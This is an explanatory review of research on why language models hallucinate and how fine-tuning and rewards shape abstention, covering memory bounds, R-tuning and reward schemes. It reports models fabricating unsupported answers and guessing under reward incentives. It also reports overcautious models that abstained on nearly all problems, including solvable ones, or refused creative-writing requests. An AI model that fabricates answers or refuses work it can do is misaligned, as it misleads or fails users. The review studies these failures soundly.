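Setting the derivative to zero gives w/x = q*/(1 − x), so x* = w/(w + q*). At 3 bits per fact, x* is 0.80 for w = 0.5, 0.89 for w = 1 and 0.97 for w = 4. The weight changes how confident the network is about the claims it accepts, but not how many of them are non-facts.

The formula also shows that x* is the share of facts, by weight, among the accepted claims. With equal numbers of facts and non-facts in training, the network accepts one non-fact for every eight facts, so x* is 8/9, or 0.89. The network is well calibrated on that mixture. If a user later asks about nine non-facts for every fact, only 47 per cent of the accepted claims are facts, but their score is still 0.89.

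### Why no threshold removes the errors

A developer might try to make such a network abstain whenever its score is below some threshold. Any threshold up to x* accepts all the facts and all the non-facts that share their score, and any higher threshold rejects them all. No later step that uses only the score can tell them apart, because their scores are identical.

A network could be built to make a different trade, in which it rejects some facts in order to accept fewer non-facts. Guo and Li show that every procedure ending in a decision to accept or reject has the same kind of limit. If f is the false-abstention rate and g the unsupported-answer rate, the memory per fact is at least

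(1 − f) log₂[(1 − f)/g] + f log₂[f/(1 − g)].

Solving this for g gives the lowest possible rate of unsupported answers at two levels of memory:

| Facts rejected (f) | Non-facts accepted (g), 3 bits per fact | Non-facts accepted (g), 6 bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.006% |

Once a network is on this frontier, reducing unsupported answers at fixed memory therefore increases false abstentions. Guo and Li connect this tradeoff with the false abstentions that other researchers have found in assistants. In an infinite universe, g reaches zero only if the network rejects everything or has unlimited memory.

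*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a simpler bound, g ≥ exp(−[R + h(α)]/α), where α is the share of facts accepted, R is the memory per fact in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and h(α) = −α ln α − (1 − α) ln(1 − α). With 3 bits per fact and half the facts accepted, the bound is also 0.4 per cent. Guo co-wrote both papers, so the agreement is more a check on the algebra than independent support.

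A network trained with log-loss can't move down the table just by becoming more cautious after training. Suppose it has 3 bits per fact and its developer makes it reject half of the claims it would have accepted. It can't tell the facts among those claims from the non-facts, so it rejects at random. It then rejects half the facts and still accepts 6.25 per cent of the non-facts. A network trained from the start to accept only half the facts could have used the same 3 bits per fact to reduce that share to 0.4 per cent.

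Looking up claims in an outside source is different, because it adds information that the weights lack. Guo and Li say this is why retrieving documents reduces hallucination.

### The experiment with 15,145 random strings

In the main experiment, the facts were 15,145 strings of 15 letters, picked at random from about 1.7 × 10²¹ possible strings. Guo and Li trained two-layer transformers with 8,767, 15,145 and 33,085 parameters, small versions of the type of network used in most language models. Each network took a string as input and returned only a score. Every training batch contained all the facts and an equal number of newly sampled non-facts, and training ran for 30,000 epochs. They repeated the training with weights of 0.25, 1, 4 and 8 on the facts, then tested each network on all the facts and 200,000 non-facts.

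These networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, even the largest could hold only about 66,000 bits, while an exact list of the facts needs about 880,000. The theory therefore predicts errors at all three sizes.

Whenever the scores on facts were concentrated near one high value, some of the non-facts scored there too. The fit to the theory was good but not exact, as the KL divergence between the actual score distributions was about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum for the same losses. With a low weight on facts, both distributions spread out instead of gathering at two points, which Guo and Li attribute to the design of the network and its output function. They used the same random seed for all the experiments, so the results don't show how much a network would vary between runs.

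### Why a heavier weight on facts increased the errors

In the theory, q* depends only on memory, but in the experiments, the networks gave high scores to more non-facts when the weight on facts was higher. The theory is compatible with these results because it holds memory fixed, whereas the trained networks stored less about each fact as the weight increased.

In a separate set of runs by Guo and Li, the minimum memory implied by the network's losses fell from 1.61 to 1.31 bits per fact when the weight rose from 1 to 4. Under the formula for log-loss, q* rose from about 33 to 40 per cent, and x* from 0.75 to 0.91. If memory had stayed at 1.61 bits, x* would still have risen to 0.92, but q* would have stayed at 33 per cent.

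Giving each fact a weight of 4 has the same effect on the average loss as including four facts for every non-fact. The weights in the main experiment, from 0.25 to 8, are therefore equivalent to training sets in which non-facts make up 80, 50, 20 and 11 per cent of the examples. The experiment thus tests the mixing ratio, with "reject" as the abstention label. The networks trained with the smallest effective share of non-facts made the most unsupported judgements.

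The paper does not isolate why the networks stored less. A likely reason is that a network can score all facts highly without storing any of them, by giving every string a high score. Only the loss on non-facts penalizes this, and that loss becomes a smaller share of the total as the weight on facts rises.

Guo and Li advise developers to emphasize the rejection of non-facts during training. That should help if it leads the network to store more, but it also lowers x*. At 3 bits per fact and a weight of 0.25, x* is 0.67, so a fixed threshold of 0.75 would reject every fact.

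### Fine-tuning a pretrained model on identifiers

The main experiment used networks with no previous training. Guo and Li also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model from Alibaba with about 2 billion parameters, on two lists of 10,000 identifiers. One list contained random 13-digit numbers, and the other contained ISBNs, the 13-digit numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. To make a false ISBN, they kept the first four digits of a real one, picked the next eight at random and calculated the correct check digit. The false ISBN therefore had the same format as a real one, and it might even have belonged to a real book outside the list.

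They froze the model's original parameters and trained a small adapter of 104,448 or 208,896 added parameters. Across twelve runs with weights from 0.5 to 4, the facts again clustered near one high score, and a noticeable share of non-facts scored there too. The KL divergence was 14 to 22 per cent above the minimum.

The overhead was similar for ISBNs and random numbers, which Guo and Li take as a sign that pretraining did not measurably change the trade-off between memory and errors. Pretraining mainly made the fine-tuning faster. But the false ISBNs had the same prefixes and valid check digits as the real ones, so general knowledge about ISBNs was little help in telling them apart. Pretraining could matter more for claims that a model can partly judge by their content.

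The larger adapter stored only about 0.17 bits per parameter. In one ISBN run, this came to about 3.4 bits per fact, measured by the actual divergence. At the 2 bits per parameter that the small transformers reached, the larger adapter could have held about 418,000 bits, more than the roughly 313,000 needed for an exact list of 10,000 random 13-digit numbers. Adapters may be unable to store information that densely, but the result shows that the errors depend on the memory a network uses, which can be far below what its size suggests.

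### How much memory a large model has for random facts

Guo and Li give two reasons why a large language model could have little memory for random facts such as birthdays, despite its billions of parameters. First, training methods that help a model generalize also make it less likely to memorize individual examples. Second, if total memory is limited, random facts compete for it with grammar, reasoning and other regular patterns, which a model learns first because they reduce the loss on much more text.

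As evidence, Guo and Li cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters reached only about 40 per cent accuracy on entities that appeared four times in training, and a model with 7.2 million parameters hallucinated nearly all of them. This shows that rare facts are hard to store, but Guo and Li mention no training to reject false profiles. The fabrications could therefore come from the lack of an abstention label as well as from limited memory. Neither the experiment nor the theory gives the number of bits per fact in a commercial assistant, so the 12.5 per cent figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how often such an assistant makes things up.

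### Random facts, a closed world and a vast universe

The theorem assumes that the facts have no pattern, so the network must store each one separately. Much real knowledge is more regular. A model that has learned the calendar can reject a birthday on 31 February without knowing anything about the person. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, call random facts a null model, meaning a baseline without any such regularities. They show that the same memory covers more questions if one stored fact determines the answers to several of them.

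Learning regularities also takes memory. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to a world with both rules and random facts, and find that learning either leaves less memory for the other. In their experiments, adding facts that follow from rules did not necessarily help a network tell true random facts from false ones, although this trade-off was less severe in larger networks.

The closed world is also a simplification, because a claim missing from the training data may still be true. For a random fact such as someone's birthday, a model that never saw the answer should abstain whether or not a proposed date is correct. But when the model can infer the answer from a rule, rejecting everything outside the training data would produce false abstentions. Xu and colleagues therefore treat being true and being in the training data as separate properties.

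The third assumption is that non-facts vastly outnumber facts. If every person has one birthday among 365 dates, one claim in 365 is true, which is rare but not vanishingly so. Guo and Li tested shares of 0.3, 3 and 30 per cent by shrinking the universe, and the networks accepted some non-facts with high confidence in all six runs. The fit to the theory was worse at 30 per cent, where the measured divergence was 40 to 45 per cent above the minimum, compared with 12 to 20 per cent at the lower shares. (They describe 0.3 per cent as the share in their main experiment, but that would imply a universe of about 5 million strings, far fewer than the number of possible 15-letter strings.)

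Another gap is that these networks judge finished claims, whereas an assistant has to write an answer. Wang and colleagues study a learner that does produce answers. It compresses the answers to the questions it has seen into a limited memory, then answers every question, including those it has not seen. The memory limit does not count the record of which questions the learner has seen, though Wang and colleagues note that storing this record would take extra memory. With the record, the learner could abstain on exactly the questions it had never seen. Guo and Li's theorem gives the amount of memory needed to store an approximate version of it.

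Storing the day and month of a birthday takes log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits per person. Recognizing which names belong to those people takes about 3 more bits per person if the network is allowed to mistakenly accept one unfamiliar name in eight. A network that used no memory for recognizing names could still recall every birthday it had learned, but it would also give a date for an unfamiliar name such as Maren Tolquist.

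## Fine-tuning on questions the model cannot answer

Guo and Li trained their networks to reject every non-fact, so their task defined the right response to an unlisted string. A developer who fine-tunes a language model to answer questions has to choose how it should respond when it doesn't know the answer. If the pretrained model doesn't know when someone was born, the developer can train it to give the true date or to say "I don't know". Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that this choice also affects how the model responds to other questions it can't answer.

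Developers were already relabelling such questions with "I don't know", a method called R-tuning that is widely used, according to *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025). Kang and colleagues cite R-tuning as earlier work. They added the blind guess as an explanation of why it works, and a control experiment in which they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to randomly chosen questions. They developed the explanation from an earlier study, also led by Katie Kang, of how image and text classifiers handle unusual inputs.

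### Constant predictions on distant inputs

A common view was that neural networks behave erratically on inputs unlike their training examples. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more regular pattern. As the inputs became more distant from the training data, the networks' outputs tended to drift towards one constant prediction. It was usually close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output with the lowest average training loss when the network has to ignore its input:

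f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ).

Here N is the number of training examples, yᵢ is the label of example i, and L is the loss. For a classifier trained with log-loss, f* is the frequency of each label in the training data. If a tenth of the training pictures show cars, a network that has fully reverted to the constant gives "car" a probability of 10 per cent for any picture.

They tested this on eight datasets with three loss functions. To measure how far a test set was from the training data, they trained a small separate classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the main network's outputs came to the constant. The evidence for text is thinner than for images. It comes from one dataset of Amazon reviews, and they kept only the new reviews that the model had misclassified, to make the shift larger.

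The cause seems to be how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the bias. In the image classifiers, distant inputs matched the weights less well than training inputs did, so their signal shrank from layer to layer until the biases largely determined the output. The biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant.

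There were exceptions. Pictures of digits that an algorithm had altered to fool the classifier produced stronger internal signals than unaltered pictures did, and the outputs moved away from the constant. The outputs of a network that estimated people's ages from photographs also moved away from the constant when the photographs contained speckled noise. The network gave higher ages, perhaps because it treated the rough texture as wrinkles.

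Kang and colleagues then used the pattern to make a network abstain. They trained it to predict the reward for each possible response to a picture from one of ten classes, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Guessing a class without looking at the picture earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards approached −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so a program that chose the response with the highest predicted reward abstained more often. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained on distant inputs, because "abstain" was not the correct label for any of its training pictures.

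### When networks diverge instead

Other networks' errors grow as inputs move away from the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a small network to calculate x² for values between −3 and 3. At x = 200 it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Its output grew in a straight line outside the training range, so the error increased without limit.

Rocha and colleagues expect this divergence in networks that output an unrestricted number and have no normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network. A language model has normalization layers and outputs probabilities that must sum to 1, so it can't diverge in this way, though it can still give a wrong word a probability close to 1. They cite earlier work on classifiers that become arbitrarily confident far from their data, so bounded outputs allow reversion to a constant but don't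 guarantee it. They also consider reversion more dangerous than divergence in some respects, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an absurd number. A false birthday that looks ordinary, for example, is easy to believe.

### The blind guess

The 2023 classifiers reverted to a constant that reflected all their training labels. A pretrained language model is in a different position, because it already knows the answers to some of its fine-tuning questions. Kang and colleagues therefore proposed that its default response depends only on the fine-tuning examples it doesn't know:

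P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unknown examples.

P is a probability distribution over responses, and sᵢ is what the developer supplies for example i, either a target response or a rule for rewarding responses. The question doesn't appear in the formula. P_unf is the single response distribution that would do best if the model used it for all the unknown examples.

A model learns this guess because it is easier to learn than the answers. If pretraining has already connected a question with its answer, fine-tuning only has to bring that answer out. An unknown fact has no such connection, so the model would have to store the answer from a few exposures. Changing how it responds to unknown questions in general lowers the loss on all of them at once. This requires the model to distinguish known questions from unknown ones internally. The flatter probabilities for unfamiliar people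 in Zucchet and colleagues' biographies suggest that models can do this.

In supervised fine-tuning, the blind guess gives each target a probability equal to its frequency among the unknown examples. Suppose 25 per cent of these targets are "I don't know" and the rest are answers. If we consider only whether the model answers or abstains, the average loss is 0.56 when the model gives abstention a probability of 25 per cent and 0.69 when it gives it 50 per cent. The loss is infinite if the model always abstains or always answers.

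### Multiple-choice questions with skewed targets

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. One set of experiments used MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, A to D. They counted a question as unknown if the pretrained model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70 per cent (a negative log-probability above 0.36). Half the fine-tuning examples were known and half unknown. In one version of the data, the targets in both halves were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the known half stayed the same, but the targets for the unknown half were split evenly between B and C.

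Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on even targets moved towards 25 per cent for each letter, and the model trained on skewed targets moved towards an even split between B and C.

The skewed data also help distinguish the blind guess from the older constant, which averages over all the training labels. Across both halves of the data, B and C each made up 37.5 per cent of the targets and A and D 12.5 per cent each. A model reverting to the overall average would have kept a quarter of its probability on A and D between them. The model instead moved towards B and C alone, which fits the blind guess better.

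### The same number of labels in different places

For open-ended questions they used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Here a question counted as unknown if the pretrained model got it wrong in more than 6 of 12 attempts. They fine-tuned three models on the same questions with different targets:

| Targets for unknown questions | Targets for known questions | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
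|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" | Correct answers | More abstention |
| "I don't know" on a random share, otherwise correct answers | The same | No change in abstention |

The random labelling used the same number of "I don't know" targets as the labelling that put them all on unknown questions, but only the model trained with the second labelling became selective. The model trained with random labels abstained at about the same rate on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

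This control rules out the simplest explanation of R-tuning's effect, that any exposure to "I don't know" makes a model more careful. The effect depends on which questions get abstention labels as well as on how many do. At the chosen threshold, a question that Llama 2 answered correctly in 5 of 12 attempts got an abstention label, so the model also learned to withhold some answers it would often have got right.

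### 500 labels among 10,000 examples

When "I don't know" labels are scarce, their placement can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has 10,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 2,000 are unknown to the model, and can give 500 of them the target "I don't know". If all 500 go on unknown questions, they make up a quarter of the targets in that group, so the blind guess is 25 per cent abstention. If the developer picks the 500 at random from the whole set, only about 100 land on unknown questions, and the blind guess is 5 per cent abstention. The other 400 or so land on known questions, where they also make up 5 per cent of the targets and teach the model to abstain on questions it can answer.

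(Kang and colleagues labelled every unknown question in the selective version. With the numbers above, that would take 2,000 labels, for a blind guess of 100 per cent abstention, compared with 20 per cent if the labels were random.)

How these shares affect the model's answers depends on how the program picks words. If it samples each word according to its probability, a model that relies entirely on its blind guess abstains on 25 or 5 per cent of unknown questions. At 25 per cent, a user who asked for Maren Tolquist's birthday four times would have a 68 per cent chance of seeing "I don't know" at least once, but a 99.6 per cent chance of seeing at least one date.

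Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word, can turn the same share into abstention every time or never. "I don't know" competes at the first word, so the outcome depends on how the alternatives begin:

| How answers begin | Share of "I don't know" needed to win | At 25% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the same word every time, as in "She was born on…" | over 50% | Answers | Answers |
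| With one of four equally likely letters | over 20% | Abstains | Answers |
| With the month | about 8% | Abstains | Answers |
| With the day of the month | about 3% | Abstains | Abstains |

Under greedy decoding, a model can therefore abstain even when few of its labels are abstentions, if the possible answers are spread over many first words. Changing the answer format can reverse this result. Even labels assigned at random could make the model abstain selectively. If 5 per cent of questions were randomly labelled "I don't know", the correct answer to a known question would still have about 95 per cent of the probability, so the model would give it. On an unknown birthday question answered with the day first, 5 per cent would be enough for "I don't know" to win.

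This arithmetic applies to an ideal blind guess, and real models have partial knowledge that favours some answers over others. But it limits what we can conclude from the TriviaQA control. Kang and colleagues compared sampled responses, so their finding that random labels produce indiscriminate abstention may not hold for greedy decoding.

### Rewards that favour guessing or abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the blind guess is the response with the highest average reward on the unknown examples. Kang and colleagues gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earns 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75 on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining in the scheme that scores abstaining −3, but not in the scheme that scores it 0. In the second scheme, answering beats abstaining only when confidence is above 60 per cent.

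The best policy here is all or nothing, unlike in supervised fine-tuning. If the model abstains on a share a of the unknown questions and guesses on the rest, its average reward changes in a straight line with a. The highest point is at one end of the line, so a blind guess should either always abstain or never do so. (The two are equally good only if guessing and abstaining earn exactly the same.)

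As expected, on both TriviaQA and a version of MMLU with a fifth option for abstaining, models that scored −3 for abstaining made more random guesses as the questions became less familiar, while models that scored 0 abstained more. Under the first scheme, the incentive to guess on an obscure trivia question is tiny. A guess with one chance in 1,000 of being right earns −2.995 on average, compared with −3 for abstaining. The model may have learned to answer mainly from questions it had a better chance of getting right, where the advantage of guessing is much larger, and then generalized this behavior to the rest.

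The models' starting points probably helped. Before reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to make the MMLU model abstain about half the time and the TriviaQA model about 40 per cent of the time, so answering and abstaining were both common enough for the algorithm to reinforce either one.

### Later experiments with three-way rewards

Several later papers use a more general form of this reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a correct answer scores +1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer −λ, so a model maximizes its reward by abstaining when its confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Kang and colleagues' scheme with 0 for abstaining is equivalent to λ = 1.5, which gives the same 60 per cent threshold. The common choice of +1, 0 and −1 gives a threshold of 50 per cent. *TIAR* (2026) criticizes this choice because the threshold stays fixed however difficult the training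 questions are.

All these thresholds assume that the model can act on its chance of being right on each question. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a similar rule creates an incentive to abstain below a chosen confidence but does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that the per-question calculation can fail badly. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems with numerical answers and told it to reply "I don't know" if it wasn't sure. Before reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 2 per cent of the held-out problems. With penalties below a critical value, λ*, it still answered nearly every problem, including most of those where its earlier success rate was too low to justify an answer. With a penalty of four times λ*, it abstained on at least 99 per cent of 500 held-out problems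 in both runs, including every problem it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

At the larger penalty, an answer was worth giving only if it had about a 90 per cent chance of being right. When the model answered during training, it was right only 77 to 80 per cent of the time. Abstaining was therefore better on average, but worse for problems the model could reliably solve. The model seems to have treated the whole training set alike, without separating the problems it could solve from the others. It became somewhat selective only when the penalty was slightly above λ*, abstaining on 11 per cent of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1 per cent of the rest.

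Two differences from Kang and colleagues' runs could explain the contrast. The Qwen model rarely abstained at the start, and it had to judge whether it could work out an answer, which may be harder than recognizing an unfamiliar fact.

Some training methods cannot correct a model once it abstains on everything. These methods sample a group of responses to the same question and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every response is "I don't know", they all score 0, so none is reinforced. *KARL* (2026) reports that learning can stop this way under a fixed three-way reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) collects similar reports from other groups, including one of an "abstention trap", and derives the failures they describe from a theory of the training process. Developers can also shift the balance between answering and abstaining by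 changing the share of unanswerable problems in the training set.

### Reward models make blind guesses too

Checking every response against a source is slow, so developers often train a second network, a reward model, to predict the score. Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model's scores for unfamiliar statements also depend on the unfamiliar examples in its training data. When those examples were all true, the model gave high scores to unfamiliar statements, whether true or false, and when the examples were all false, it gave low scores.

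One experiment on biographies and plot summaries compared a reward model that tended to score unfamiliar claims too highly with a more cautious one. After reinforcement learning with the cautious reward model, 64 per cent of the claims in biographies were true, compared with 53 per cent with the other reward model and 47 per cent with supervised fine-tuning alone. For plot summaries, the figures were 80, 54 and 45 per cent.

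### Replications and challenges

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the closest replication, using longer answers and a newer model, Qwen 3 4B. They split each target response in an ordinary instruction dataset into separate claims. To find out whether the pretrained model knew a claim, they asked it five differently worded questions and sampled two answers to each. Another language model then rewrote the responses without the unknown claims, and could write a refusal if too little was left to answer the prompt.

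In one experiment they kept the same 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers but changed which factual claims the ordinary answers contained. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims among the factual claims in the answers | Refusals | Supported claims in the remaining biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three training sets had the same number of abstention labels, but the number of refusals fell from 214 to 4. The blind guess is a plausible explanation. When the ordinary answers contained only known claims, refusals were almost the only targets that involved missing knowledge. In the other two training sets, many ordinary answers also taught the model to state things it didn't know, and these greatly outnumbered the refusals. This would also explain why the sets with 50 per cent and 0 per cent known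 claims gave such similar results. The comparison is limited because Becker and colleagues ran it on one model and one dataset, and because the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.5 to 12.6 as the unknown share rose.

The extra caution also made the model abstain more often on answerable questions. In a test that paired real questions with versions containing invented nouns, the main method raised abstention on the unanswerable questions to 79 per cent, from 51 per cent with standard fine-tuning. The reported precision implies that abstention on the answerable questions rose from about 24 to 47 per cent, so the gap widened only from 27 to 32 points. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing.

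A model may also associate the abstention label with something other than its own lack of knowledge. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an explicit instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. Without the instruction in the test prompts, its accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The blind guess does not depend on the individual question, but it can still vary with any other part of the prompt that predicts the label.

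Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, conclude that the new facts they taught models interfered with stored facts about similar names. They question whether training on unknown facts does harm mainly by teaching a model to answer regardless of what it knows. They fine-tuned models to assign invented places to real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. Both kinds gave the model the same practice in answering questions beyond its knowledge. But after a million name-like examples, accuracy on facts the model had known before fell by as much as 39 percentage points from its peak, compared with at most 4 points for the identifiers.

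This result concerns questions the model could once answer, whereas the blind guess concerns questions it never could, so both explanations can be right. However, the argument for the blind guess assumes that unknown answers are hard to learn, and the models in this experiment learned all the invented facts. With enough training, a model can lower its loss by memorizing each answer, and the formula no longer determines how it responds to the next unfamiliar name. The invented names were also much closer to real cities in the model's internal representations than the identifiers were. A model may therefore treat a name made of ordinary-looking parts, such as Maren Tolquist, as more familiar than it should, which would make the fallback to "I don't know" less reliable.

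## Relabelling unknown facts as "I don't know"

By 2023, John Schulman, Yoav Goldberg and others had suggested that fine-tuning a model on facts it has not learned teaches it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment on PaLM 2-S, a now long-outdated Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They also tested whether relabelling the unknown facts as "I don't know" would prevent the harm. Meta took a similar view of new facts when it built Llama 3, and chose fine-tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

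### Sorting questions by what the model knew

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from Wikidata entries in fixed forms, such as "Where was X born?" Gekhman and colleagues trained on 12 of these forms. To find out whether the model knew an answer, they showed it the question after four solved examples of the same form, using ten different sets of examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 attempts per question. They classed a question as unknown only if every attempt was wrong, which was the case for 27,673 of the 81,700 training questions, or about a third. One of them was "Where is Benedict located?", to which the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County.

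They divided the known questions into three levels. At the highest level, the most probable answer was right with all ten sets of examples, and at the middle level it was right with only some of them. At the lowest level it was never right, but at least one randomly sampled answer was.

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions, always with the correct answer as the target, and varied the share of unknown questions from 0 to 100 per cent. Within each set, this share was the same for every form of question. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, by which time the model gave the target answer to every training question. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training set, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining.

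### Slow to learn, harmful once learned

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of development questions peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, the unknown examples did almost no harm, and the model scored about the same as one trained only on the known examples.

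With longer training, the unknown examples greatly reduced accuracy. When a model was trained only on these examples, its accuracy fell from 37.5 per cent at its best point to 25.8 per cent after 50 epochs. On test questions from the highest level of knowledge, its accuracy fell from 95.6 to 55.8 per cent.

Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear equation to the results from all epochs and training sets:

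accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same for unknown examples. The equation accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. This is also how far accuracy fell in the run with that mixture, from 43.0 per cent at the best point to 38.8 per cent at the end. (The same pattern held, more weakly, for seven forms of question that were not in the training data.)

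Most of these errors are on questions the model could answer before the extra training, because it gets the unknown test questions wrong either way. Gekhman and colleagues did not test whether the model had forgotten these answers or still stored them but failed to produce them. Kaplan and colleagues later found interference between similar names, which is one possible cause of the errors.

### What the new labels gained and lost

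Gekhman and colleagues used the training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and changed the target answer for each unknown question to "I don't know". This made "I don't know" the model's default answer to an unfamiliar question. At early stopping, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. After 50 epochs, it answered 55.6 per cent and again got 61.8 per cent of those right.

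The accuracy figures with and without relabelling have different denominators, because one model answered everything and the other did not. Expressed as shares of all test questions, the results are:

| Targets for unknown questions | Training stopped | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Early | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answers | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
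| "I don't know" | Early | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At early stopping, relabelling reduced wrong answers by 34.6 percentage points and right answers by 6.7, or about five wrong answers for each right one. If a right answer scores one point and an abstention scores zero, the model trained on relabelled data scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points.

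Although accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8 per cent, the share of all questions it got right fell by 1.9 points between early stopping and the end of training, as it abstained more. Without relabelling, that share fell by 4.2 points. The drop was probably smaller with relabelling because a model can learn to say "I don't know" without storing anything about Benedict or Hubbard County, so there is less new material to interfere with what the model already knows.

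Gekhman and colleagues did not report how many of the abstentions were false, but a minimum can be calculated from their test set. Unknown questions make up 33.0 per cent of it, and the model abstained on 41.3 per cent. Even if it abstained on every unknown question, the other 8.3 points must have come from known ones, so it falsely abstained on at least 12 per cent of the known questions. After 50 epochs the minimum is 17 per cent. Many of these false abstentions may be on questions from the lowest level of knowledge, which the model would probably have got wrong anyway. The test covers only one model and one mixture, so it does not show how the trade-off varies with the share of "I don't know" labels.

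### Refusal-aware tuning step by step

Zhang and colleagues had introduced this kind of relabelling, R-tuning, in 2023, and Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, developed several versions of it for Llama 2 Chat, an assistant from Meta. Researchers now call the general approach refusal-aware tuning. Yang and colleagues' basic version has four steps:

1. Probe the model. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions and checked them against the reference answers.
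2. Split the questions. A question with at least one right answer in ten counted as known, and the rest as unknown.
3. Relabel. The target for an unknown question became an apology for not being able to answer. For a known question, they used one of the model's own correct answers.
4. Fine-tune the model on all 8,000 questions with the new targets.

Because the known targets are the model's own answers, this training set contains no facts that the model has never produced.

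The basic version treats a question that the model gets right once in ten attempts like one it always gets right. Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the dwarf in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a model answers correctly ("Gimli") in three of ten attempts. The basic version trains the model to answer "Gimli". Another version puts a statement of confidence before the answer, either as a percentage or in words such as "I'm not completely sure about this". A third includes the question in the training set ten times, with "Gimli" as the answer in three and the apology in seven.

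They compared these with the same model before training, and with a prompt that allowed the untrained model to decline. A known question here is one that the original model answered correctly on a single attempt. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model on new TriviaQA questions were:

| Method | Unsupported-answer rate | False-abstention rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 0% | 73.7% |
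| Prompt only | 66.2% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Basic relabelling | 52.3% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 41.1% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Confidence as a percentage | 38.9% | 12.4% | 69.8% |
| Ten copies of each question | 32.3% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The basic version beat the prompt on all three measures, so the training did more than make the model generally reluctant to answer. Among the trained versions, the one with ten copies gave the fewest unsupported answers and had the most false abstentions. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues tested with greedy decoding. Under greedy decoding, a model that has learned to say Gimli 30 per cent of the time and to apologize 70 per cent of the time always apologizes. Ten copies therefore raise the success rate needed for an answer from one in ten to roughly one in two.

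The training did not noticeably affect performance on other tasks. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of replies to requests for summaries, creative writing and similar work on a scale of 1 to 10. The original model averaged 8.62, and two of the trained versions averaged 8.61 and 8.56.

### Where false abstentions come from

The split between known and unknown questions is an estimate. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail 60 per cent of the time, but 170 attempts will almost never all fail. Gekhman and colleagues confirmed that fewer attempts give a noisier split. When they used fewer than ten sets of solved examples, the fine-tuned model answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly.

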